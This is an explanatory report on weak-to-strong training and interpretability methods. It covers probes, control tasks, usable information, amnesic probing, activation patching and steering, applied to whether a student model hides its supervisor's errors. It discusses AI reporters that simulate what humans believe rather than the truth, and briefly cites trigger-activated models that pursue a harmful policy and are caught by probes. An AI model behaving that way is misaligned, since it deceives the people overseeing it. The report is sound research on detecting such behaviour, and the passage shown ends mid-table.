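# Decodable and used information in models trained by a weaker supervisor

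## What do "decodable" and "used" mean for a student trained by a weaker supervisor?

A neural network computes many numbers between its input and its answer. Information is decodable when a separate classifier can predict it from those numbers, and used when changing it inside the network changes the answer. A network can contain decodable information that has no effect on its output. The difference matters in weak-to-strong training, where a capable model (the student) learns from labels supplied by a less capable model or a person (the supervisor). Some of those labels are wrong. The student may learn to answer correctly where the supervisor erred while its internal numbers still encode what the supervisor would have answered.

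### Weak-to-strong training

Developers steer language models largely through human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works when the raters can tell good outputs from bad, but it is much less clear what happens when the output is a million lines of code that no rater can follow. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied that situation by analogy in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A small model stood in for the human raters and a large model for a superhuman model, and they tested whether the large model ended up better than its teacher.

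The procedure takes three rounds of fine-tuning, or further training of an already trained model on a narrower task. Burns and colleagues first fine-tune a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels. Its predictions on new examples become the weak labels. They then fine-tune a large model, the student, on the weak labels. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels to estimate how well it could do with perfect supervision. This last model, the ceiling, is only for measurement, because someone training a superhuman model would have no correct labels with which to make one.

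The hope is that the student learns the truth and not the supervisor's errors. The reason for thinking it might is that the large model has already learned a great deal in its original training, so the labels need only point it to the task. The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, in which all three terms are accuracies on the same test set:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

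A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and a student as good as the ceiling has a PGR of 1. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) used the small model GPT-2 to supervise the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-14B on science questions. The supervisor got 64.7% right, the student 77.9% and the ceiling 93.4%, so the student recovered 13.2 of a possible 28.7 points, a PGR of 0.46. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor. With the same two models on a set of reading-comprehension questions, the supervisor got 64.9% right and the ceiling 89.9%, but a student trained with one method got only 62.2%, a PGR of about −0.11.

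The share of the gap that students recover varies a lot by task. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, GPT-4 trained by a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when they added a confidence loss, a training term that reinforces the student's own predictions even when they conflict with the weak labels. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth. More recently, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for better methods on a preference task of this kind. The agents recovered 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers after seven days of tuning. However, the agents' methods do not transfer reliably. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered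 94% of the gap on mathematics but 47% on coding, and a production-scale trial on Claude Sonnet 4 produced no statistically significant improvement.

All of these figures compare answers. A PGR of 1 means that the student matched the ceiling's accuracy on one test set, but it does not show what else the student has learned.

### Translators and simulators

Weak labels are the supervisor's predictions, so a student that fits them perfectly has learned to predict the supervisor. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) names the good and bad outcomes of training on such labels. Its example is a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Another part, the reporter, shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond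 is still on its pedestal. People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answers.

A reporter could pass that training as a direct translator, which translates the predictor's internal representation of events into human terms, or as a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the same video and reports that. If a thief takes the diamond and rigs the camera to keep showing it, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

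If the human labellers never make a mistake, both reporters give the same answers on the training data, and it is not obvious which one training would produce. Once a labeller makes a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator copies the mistake and the translator does not. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside to concentrate on the harder case. In weak-to-strong training, the errors are present from the start. If the supervisor is wrong on a fifth of the questions, a perfect simulator of it fits every label, while a perfect translator fits four-fifths of them.

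Burns and colleagues had this worry about their own students, and they caution that their experiments may not show how easily future models could imitate a human supervisor. Their large models were not trained to predict the outputs of small models, but future models will have had a lot of practice predicting what people think and say. Imitating a human supervisor may therefore be easier for them than imitating GPT-2 was for GPT-4.

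"Translator" and "simulator" describe how a student arrives at its answers, not what information it holds. A student that answers as a direct translator might also contain all the information a simulator would need about what the supervisor would answer, especially where the supervisor errs. This report calls that information supervisor knowledge. Detecting it requires examining more than the student's answers.

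### Probes and interventions

A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A probe is a separate classifier trained to predict a property from those activations while the network stays fixed. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes the activations at layer *l* for an input *x* as *f<sub>l</sub>(x)*, and the probe as a function *g* that maps them to a guess about the property.

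Belinkov points out that the resulting accuracy depends on the choice of *g* and the probing dataset as well as the network, and that a figure like 87.8% can't be judged high or low without a comparison. A claim that a property is decodable from the activations should therefore name the family of probes used and the baseline they beat. The family is often linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations. The baseline might be the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

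That baseline is too easy to beat for supervisor knowledge. A supervisor is right most of the time, so a probe that can read the truth can already predict most of the supervisor's labels. One method in the study by Wen and colleagues trains a probe to predict the weak labels from the strong model's activations *before* that model has seen any of them, then gives priority to training examples whose labels the probe can predict. Any information such a probe finds in the activations was there before the model was trained on the supervisor's labels. Finding out what the labels added requires a control student, a model from the same base that has not been trained on this supervisor's labels.

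Information is "used" if changing it inside the model changes *a stated output* on *a stated set of inputs*. This is a causal claim, so supporting it requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. A probe cannot establish use because it only reads the activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that remains in the activations but is not accessed by any later step of the computation.

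*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares what is decodable with what is used in an image model that counts black shapes. The model keeps separate activations for each patch of the image, plus a summary from which it computes its answer. In the last layers, a linear probe could predict the total count from a single shape's patch with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, copying one shape's activations from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from one to two, although probes recovered the count there only poorly. The experiment covered one small model and 20 pairs of artificial images, but it is enough to show that neither property implies the other. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result in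 language models, where removing features that only the probe relied on flipped the model's output far less often than removing features that the probe and the model shared.

### A student with two numbers

As a toy example of these definitions, suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 yes/no questions, 500 whose true answer is yes and 500 whose true answer is no. It labels 800 correctly, with 100 errors in each group. The student's activations are two numbers, *t* and *s*. The number *t* is +1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no, and *s* encodes the supervisor's label in the same way. The readout, the last part of the network, turns these activations into an answer by taking the sign of *t*.

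| Questions | *t* | *s* | Answer | Answer after flipping *s* | Answer after flipping *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | +1 | +1 | yes | yes | no |
| 100 | +1 | −1 | yes | yes | no |
| 100 | −1 | +1 | no | no | yes |
| 400 | −1 | −1 | no | no | yes |

A probe that reads *s* correctly predicts the supervisor's label on all 1,000 questions. Random guessing would be right on about 500. A stronger baseline uses the student's answer as the prediction of the supervisor's label. It is right on 800 questions and wrong on exactly the 200 of interest, where the supervisor errs. The probe beats both baselines, so *s* is decodable by about the simplest probe possible.

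Intervening to flip *s* on every question changes none of the 1,000 answers, while flipping *t* changes all of them. So the student uses *t*, and not *s*, for its yes/no answers on these questions.

The translator's accuracy is 100%, so with a perfect ceiling its PGR is 1. If the readout instead takes the sign of *s*, a student with the same activations perfectly simulates the supervisor, with 80% accuracy and a PGR of 0. A probe gives identical results on both students, but here their answers distinguish them. The translator agrees with the supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right, so a student that agrees more often must share some of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues often saw such excess agreement in students they trained only on weak labels.

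Even in this small example, whether the supervisor's label is decodable depends on the probe, and whether it is used depends on the output and the questions. Suppose the activations held *t* and, in place of *s*, a number *e* that is +1 where the supervisor is right and −1 where it is wrong. No information would be lost, since *s* is *t* times *e*. But a linear probe cannot multiply, so the best one would predict only 900 of the 1,000 labels, while a probe that can multiply would still predict them all. Now suppose the original student had a second output that predicts the supervisor's label by reading *s*. Flipping *s* would change that output every time. If the original readout instead took the sign of *t* + *s*/2, flipping *s* would still change no answers on these 1,000 questions, because *t* always outweighs *s*/2, but *s* would decide the answer on a question where *t* was close to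 zero.

The toy example doesn't explain how training on the supervisor's labels could produce such a student. Answering by *t* makes the student disagree with 200 of its training labels, while answering by *s* would match them all. Theorists have several explanations for why students do not just copy their supervisors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) covers students that learn only a linear readout on fixed features. It argues that such a student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one of its examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds. The student's error is 3 in the world where most of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent, and 6 in the other.

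This kind of filtering does not explain the toy student. If no linear readout of the features can express an error, no linear probe on those features can find it. If *s* is linearly decodable from the features, a linear student would inherit it in full, given enough training. So filtering predicts students whose unused errors are also hard to decode, though this may not hold when fine-tuning changes the features, a case Li and Cai's linear theory does not cover. For *s* to be decodable in a student that still answers by *t*, something else has to keep the readout from using *s*. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists explanations that include stronger regularisation, which stops the student from fitting its labels too closely, and ending training before the student has fully absorbed the supervisor's errors.

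The trainer can also do this on purpose, by adding a term to the training objective that penalises the student for imitating its supervisor. Suppose the student then stops following the supervisor on the questions where the supervisor errs. The penalty appears to have worked, and flipping *s* confirms this for every question tested. But a probe can still read the supervisor's labels, including the errors, from the student's activations, and a small change to the readout would make the student simulate its supervisor. Is this remaining information harmless, or could a new prompt, another round of fine-tuning or an unfamiliar kind of question bring the supervisor's errors back into the answers?

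## What does a successful probe show?

A probe's high accuracy shows that the network uses a property only if three conditions hold. The activations must already contain the property, so that the probe does not have to compute it. The probe must detect that property rather than a correlated one. A later layer must also use the information. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* groups failures of these conditions under the name "probe causality problem". The probe's accuracy alone does not show which of these failures has occurred.

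### The probe may learn the task itself

Probes are trained by ordinary supervised learning, so if the activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, made this point and proposed control tasks as a check. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. The probe had to use the numbers ELMo computes for a word in a sentence to choose one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

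| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes tag words about equally well. But the 1,000-unit probe learns random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of the same size did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's advantage in accuracy may come from how easily a probe can identify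 individual words there.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, criticise control tasks, arguing that memorising words is a large part of knowing a language, so it is odd to prefer probes that are bad at it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Its own probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, which made it look like the least selective in the study, although a separate comparison had suggested the opposite.

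A probe for supervisor knowledge trains on the supervisor's labels, just as the student did. With enough labels, the probe can learn to imitate the supervisor from whatever the activations preserve about each question. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives an extreme case of a probe learning its task. Some image-captioning systems train a language model to write captions from the activations of a frozen image encoder. The language model is formally a probe of the encoder, but it contains much of the captioning skill.

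Random labels would not catch this problem in a student. A probe can memorise a word's random tag and reuse it when the word appears in a new sentence, but each test question is new, so every probe would score about 50% on random labels. Selectivity would then give no information beyond the probe's accuracy. Belinkov notes more generally that it is unclear how to extend control tasks from words to whole sentences. A closer equivalent would use labels the student never saw, from a different but equally accurate weak model. If the probe predicts that model's errors as well as it predicts the real supervisor's, its success is not evidence that the student learned anything specific to its supervisor.

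### Networks encode properties they do not need

A selective probe can still find a property that played no part in the network's training task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They wanted to know whether such a model encodes verb tense even when tense cannot help with the task. They trained one model on only the 69,652 sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, and a comparison model on the same number of pairs drawn from the full dataset. They then trained probes to read tense from each model's activations for other sentences, some in the past tense and some in the present.

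The probe's accuracy was nearly identical on the two models. For one architecture, the probe predicted tense with 82.8% accuracy from the past-tense-only model and 82.9% from the comparison model, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracies were also nearly identical when it predicted whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural.

Most of this information came from the word vectors the models started with, which other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same architecture from random vectors, probing accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The remaining information also did not depend on whether the task required tense. With random starting vectors, they could still read tense from the past-tense-only model with 63.1% accuracy, compared with 63.8% for its counterpart.

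They also built an artificial task in which the model had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted a *c*, which was irrelevant to the answer, into a random half of the strings. A probe could still detect the *c* with accuracy well above chance. Models with fewer hidden units encoded less of this noise, which suggests that models encode it partly because they have spare capacity.

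These were small models of a kind that transformers have since replaced. The experiments show that tense could not help the model tell the training answers apart, but proving that tense had no effect on the model's answers would take an intervention. The finding about word vectors may matter more for weak-to-strong training, where the student also starts from a pretrained model.

### The probe may read something else

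A probe trained to predict one property will also use any other property that improves its predictions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives a recent example and a way to address the problem. The experiment copies activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run, and a probe predicts which of them will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so the probe could predict well just by detecting how far into the reasoning each activation came from.

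The study controls for position by training a second probe on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. Shuffling preserves the link between position and label but removes any other link between activations and labels. The comparison uses AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with 0.5 for guessing. In the layers the study focuses on, all 50 real probes scored higher than their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so the probes were picking up more than position.

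By 2026, such checks were standard advice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that researchers report control-task baselines, use the simplest probe that works, look at trends across layers and not just the best layer, and repeat the analysis with different random seeds and data splits. It also recommends separating claims about encoding from claims about use, and testing claims about use by intervening. It describes probes as most productive for generating hypotheses and warns against judging a model's safety from probing results.

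They make an exception for detection, where the presence of information may be all that matters. They describe an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then pursue a harmful policy. A simple linear detector identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. Similarly, a developer could use a probe to find which students contain supervisor knowledge and deserve further testing, whether or not those students currently use it.

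### Why mutual information does not settle the matter

Accuracy depends heavily on the probe, so it is natural to look for a measure that does not. Mutual information is the obvious candidate. It is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a property *Y* and activations *R*, it is

$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R), \qquad H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

Here *H(Y)* is the uncertainty about *Y* before seeing the activations, and *H(Y | R)* is what remains afterwards. A label that is equally likely to be yes or no has an uncertainty of 1 bit.

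Pimentel and colleagues argue that estimating this quantity is the natural goal of probing. Nobody can compute *H(Y | R)* directly, but a probe provides an upper limit. If the probe assigns probability *q(y | r)* to the correct label, the average of −log<sub>2</sub> *q(y | r)*, known as its cross-entropy, cannot be lower than *H(Y | R)*. So

$$I(Y;R) \;\geq\; H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid R)$$

Because a better probe gives a tighter bound, Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex. They think Hewitt and Liang pose a false choice in asking whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task.

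They then prove that if different sentences always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about any property as the original text does. This makes the measure much less informative. Processing a sentence cannot create information about it, and in this case it doesn't destroy any either, because one could in principle work backwards from the activations to the sentence.

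If a supervisor always gives the same answer to the same question, mutual information cannot show what training on its labels added to the student. The text of the question determines the label, so the mutual information between the two is the full 1 bit. It is also 1 bit between the label and the activations of any model that keeps different questions distinct. That can include the student, a model that never saw this supervisor's labels, and even an untrained network.

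In practice, probes of limited size, trained on limited data, do distinguish between representations. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a transformer that represents each word in context, with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's activations must contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors. Yet the best probes they could train extracted more from BERT in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish they extracted 0.13 bits less. This happens because some functions are harder to learn from limited data. Pimentel and colleagues ended by calling for a rigorous definition of how easily information can be extracted.

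### Usable information

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer one. Their motivating example is an intercepted message. Encrypted messages about an opponent's plans have high mutual information with those plans, but are no help to someone who cannot decrypt them. Their measure therefore fixes a family *V* of allowed predictors and takes the best one in it:

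$$H_V(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in V} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\right]$$

$$I_V(R \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid R)$$

The term *f[R](Y)* is the probability that predictor *f* assigns to the correct label given the activations, and ∅ means that *f* receives no input. Usable information equals mutual information if *V* contains every possible function, but processing can increase usable information when *V* is restricted. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out, for example, that decrypting a message makes more of its information usable without increasing the mutual information.

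Hewitt and Liang and Pimentel and colleagues disagree partly about which family of probes to choose. Linear probes are well suited to the end of a network, since the last layer of a classifier requires the classes to be linearly separable. Earlier layers have no such requirement, and Davies and Khakzar report an argument that probes should resemble the network they examine, because such probes better reflect what the network itself could use. When probing for supervisor knowledge, the choice can depend on how someone might extract that knowledge. Linear probes measure what a new linear readout could extract from the student's last layer, while a larger family is more relevant if someone might retrain several layers.

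Another approach accounts for the probe's complexity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the length of the code needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The code is shorter when the property is easier to extract. Belinkov cites later work by Lovering and colleagues (2021) in which a model's predictions were more likely to reflect properties that were easier to extract by this measure. Ease of extraction may therefore be a useful clue that a model uses a property, but the evidence is correlational.

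### What a probe for supervisor knowledge has to beat

The toy supervisor from the previous section is right on 80% of questions, and half of its labels are yes. Its label *Y* therefore has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Someone who knows the true answer *T* can predict the label with 80% accuracy, which leaves

$$H(Y \mid T) = -0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.722 \text{ bits}$$

The truth therefore supplies only 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. The remaining 0.722 bits are about which questions the supervisor gets wrong, and a probe for supervisor knowledge must target them.

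Averages hide how badly the truth does on those questions. The pointwise version of usable information, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* also sets out, gives a score to each example:

$$\text{PVI}(r \to y) = \log_2 f[r](y) - \log_2 f_\varnothing(y)$$

Here *f* is the best predictor given the activations, and *f*<sub>∅</sub> is the best predictor without them. A probe that decodes only the true answer assigns it a probability of 0.8. The probe scores log<sub>2</sub>(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.68 bits on each of the 800 questions the supervisor gets right and log<sub>2</sub>(0.2/0.5) ≈ −1.32 bits on each of the 200 it gets wrong, for an average of 0.278 bits. On those 200 questions, the probe does worse than a predictor that ignores the activations and assigns each answer a probability of 0.5.

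One way to remove the truth's contribution is to probe the activations, probe a baseline *B*, and subtract. Hewitt and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose giving the baseline to both probes instead:

$$I_V(R \to Y \mid B) = H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid B, R)$$

The first probe receives the baseline and a string of zeros in place of the activations, and the second receives the baseline and the activations. Since both have the baseline, any improvement in the second must come from information in the activations that the baseline lacks.

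The two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose a student's activations contained only the toy example's number *e*, which marks where the supervisor is right or wrong. Without the true answer, *e* does not help predict the label, so it supplies 0 bits. Subtracting the truth's 0.278 bits gives −0.278 bits. But *e* and the truth together determine the label completely, so conditional probing with a family of probes that can multiply gives 0.722 − 0 = 0.722 bits, which is all the information about the supervisor's errors.

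Even after conditioning on the truth, a probe can predict the supervisor's errors from the difficulty of the question. Suppose half of the questions are hard and half are easy, with yes and no equally common in each half. The supervisor errs on 35% of the hard questions and 5% of the easy ones, which is still 20% overall.

| What the probe knows | Accuracy on the supervisor's labels | Bits supplied | Bits left |
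|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| The true answer | 80% | 0.278 | 0.722 |
| The true answer and the difficulty | 80% | 0.390 | 0.610 |
| The true answer and where the supervisor errs | 100% | 1 | 0 |

Difficulty adds 0.112 bits without changing the accuracy, since the true answer remains the best guess even on hard questions. A probe trained to predict whether the supervisor erred would reach an AUROC of about 0.73 from difficulty alone. A capable model could encode difficulty without any training from this supervisor, so this score could be mistaken for evidence that the model had learned about the supervisor.

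Researchers could add a measure of difficulty to the baseline, but there will always be other confounds. The supervisor may fall for a common misconception that the student also read about in pretraining, or it may be misled by unusual wording that any language model would register. Nobody can list all of these in advance. A control student should contain most of them already, because it shares the student's base model. The quantity of interest is then what the student's activations add to the truth and the control student's activations:

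$$I_V(R_{\text{student}} \to Y \mid T, R_{\text{control}})$$

The untouched base model is the simplest control, but a student fine-tuned on other labels is a better one. Fine-tuning on any labels for the task might make the truth and the difficulty easier to decode, and a comparison with the base model can't separate that effect from the effect of this particular supervisor. Ravichander and colleagues avoided a similar problem by training their comparison models on equal amounts of data. Here, the control student could train on the same questions with correct labels, or with labels from a different weak model of equal accuracy. The second option also matches the amount of error in the labels. However, weak models often make the same mistakes, so the control student may learn some of this supervisor's errors from the other weak model. The comparison will then understate what the original student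 learned from its supervisor.

Some difference will appear even when there is nothing to find, because two students trained on identical labels with different random seeds will not have identical activations, and a probe with twice as many inputs can fit its training data more closely. A useful check is to replace the real student with a second control student, which should add about 0 bits to the first control. Any apparent gain shows how large a difference can arise by chance.

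### What a failed probe shows

Belinkov quotes early probing papers that took low accuracy to mean that a network does not represent a property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* now lists that conclusion among the misuses of probing. Low accuracy shows only that one family of probes, trained on one dataset, did not find the property in one part of the network.

The probe family is often the limiting factor. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can have high mutual information with a property but little usable information if it encodes the property in a highly nonlinear way. For example, the number *e* adds exactly 0 bits to the truth for a standard linear probe that outputs probabilities. This is true even though a linear rule gets 900 of the 1,000 labels right, because a probe using that rule loses at least as many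 bits on its 100 errors as it gains on the other labels.

Data is also scarce, because a set of 1,000 labelled questions contains only 200 of the supervisor's errors, while a large model has thousands of activations at each layer. A probe can easily fit 200 errors by accident and learn nothing that carries over to new questions. The information may also be at a different layer or word position from the one the researcher chose. Even if a property really is hard to decode, it can still influence the answers, as in Huang and Chang's image model.

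A probe's failure to find a supervisor's errors in a student is more informative with a positive control. Researchers could train another student until it copies its supervisor's errors, then run the same probe on it at the same layer and with the same amount of data. If the probe finds the errors in that student but not in the one under study, the failure is some evidence of a difference between the two students. If it finds them in neither, the probe was probably too weak to be informative.

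## How can one test whether a model uses what a probe reads?

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it from the activations, swap in its value from another input, or push the activations in the direction a probe reads, and then check whether the answers change. But each of these edits can change other things too, or produce effects that never occur when the model runs normally.

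### Removing the property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed six properties, one at a time, from the final activations of BERT and measured how well it could still predict words. The removal works in rounds:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Delete the directions that the probe reads, by projecting the activations onto the directions it ignores.
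3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until a new probe does no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.

A drop in word-prediction accuracy after this removal does not show that BERT used the property, since deleting almost anything from the activations can do damage. Elazar and colleagues added two controls. One deletes the same number of random directions, and the other restores the correct value of the property and retrains BERT's last step. If accuracy recovers after the property is restored, its absence can account for the damage; if not, the removal also deleted something else.

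Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. The figure is so high because the word itself was in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
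| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

How easily a probe could decode a property had almost no rank correlation with how much removing it hurt the model (p = 0.871). This is weak evidence on its own, because with only six properties a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Removing different properties also meant deleting very different numbers of directions, so Elazar and colleagues caution against ranking the properties by importance.

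A probe's margin over its baseline does not reliably show how much BERT uses a property. The probe for phrase starts beat its baseline by 26 points, yet removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. The probe for named entities, such as people and places, beat its baseline by only 7 points, but removing that information lowered accuracy by 11 points, compared with 1 point for removing random directions. The dependency result is much less informative because removing that information deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much.

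The result also depends on the inputs. Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the target word hidden, as it is during BERT's training. Removing information about phrase ends then lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. The effect can also differ greatly between types of word, which an average does not show. With the target hidden, removing information about part of speech (12 classes) lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%.

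This method hides a property only from linear probes. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers still recovered most of it, losing 6 to 13 points. So if an edit leaves the model's answers unchanged, it may have failed to remove the information.

For supervisor knowledge, the opposite error is just as likely. The toy student that answers by the truth, *t*, ignores the supervisor's label, *s*. The first probe reads *s*, and the first round deletes it. But *t* still predicts the supervisor's label with 80% accuracy, so the second probe reads *t*, and the second round deletes that too. The student can now only guess, even though it never used *s*. In a network with thousands of other activations, deleting two random directions would have almost no effect, so the first control would not reveal the error.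 The second control would, because a student that gets back only the supervisor's label can reach 80% accuracy but not its original 100%.

More precise removal helps. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original method with two alternatives. With the original method, random deletions did more harm than the targeted removal in two of three cases, which leaves no evidence that the model used the property. This did not happen with either alternative. Mean projection, one of the alternatives, deletes only the directions along which the average activations for different labels differ. In the toy example, it preserves all of the student's answers.

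### Swapping activations between inputs

Activation patching replaces activations from one run with activations from another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers run the model on that sentence and store the activations of one component, such as a layer. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activations inserted at the same place. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that component matters for recalling where the landmark is.

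Swapping a whole component carries over everything that differs between the two inputs, so the choice of inputs determines what the test can show. To test whether the student uses supervisor knowledge, the two questions should have the same true answer and similar difficulty, but different labels from the supervisor. If the swap then changes the student's answer, a difference in the true answer can't be the reason. The toy student passes this test because swapping both of its numbers between two such questions changes only *s*, and its answer stays the same.

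An interchange intervention uses the same operation to test a specific hypothesis about how the model computes its answer. The researcher writes a simple algorithm with an intermediate variable, works out what the answer should be if that variable took its value from the other input, and checks whether the swap produces that answer. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) measure success by the percentage of swaps that give the predicted answer. They report values of around 85% from earlier work on how the language model Alpaca solves a simple reasoning task. A high percentage supports the algorithm as a description of the model, but only for the kinds of inputs and swaps tested.

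A property may occupy only one direction within a component. Researchers can then swap the activations along that direction and leave the rest alone. If *v* is a direction of length 1, and *h<sub>A</sub>* and *h<sub>B</sub>* are the activations on the two inputs, patching from A into B gives

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v$$

The direction can come from a probe, or a training procedure can search for one that changes the model's answers in the desired way. Such a search finds directions with strong effects, but the model may not normally use them.

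### Pushing along the probe's direction

The weights of a linear probe also define a direction, *w*. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

The sign of α determines which of the two labels steering pushes towards. Steering needs no second input, and researchers can vary its strength. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) tests a related edit that moves the activations to the other side of the probe's decision boundary.

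If pushing along *w* changes the answer, the output is sensitive to that direction. But differences along *w* may not affect the answer in normal use, because a strong enough push can create activations that no real input produces. For example, in the version of the toy student that answers by the sign of *t* + *s*/2, *s* is always +1 or −1 on the 1,000 questions and never decides the answer. Steering *s* up to +3 still changes every "no" to "yes". This correctly shows that the readout gives some weight to *s*, but it would be misleading about whether *s* decides the answers to those questions.

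Steering is more convincing evidence when the push along *w* is no larger than the natural difference between two inputs, especially if random pushes of the same length have much less effect. But a probe trained on a supervisor's labels may partly read the truth, and steering along *w* would then change the student's answers because *w* encodes the truth, not because the student uses a representation of the supervisor's labels.

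### The features behind a truth probe

The September 2026 study *Decodability is Not Causality* shows how much a single probe can mix together. Its truth probe separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with an AUROC of 0.98 when the model is prompted to answer incorrectly. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features of which only a few are active at once, to extract 16,384 features from one layer. It ranked these features by how closely they align with the probe's direction, and separately by how much small changes in them affect the model's choice between "True" and "False".

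The two rankings barely agreed. Their rank correlation was 0.10, and their top 100 features had only 12 in common. The second ranking is an estimate from gradients, so the study also deleted sets of features and counted how often the answer flipped. Deleting 54 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 27% of answers. The corresponding figures were 6% for features that only the probe ranked highly and 1% for random features. Sets of exactly 16 features allow a fairer comparison:

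| 16 deleted features | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
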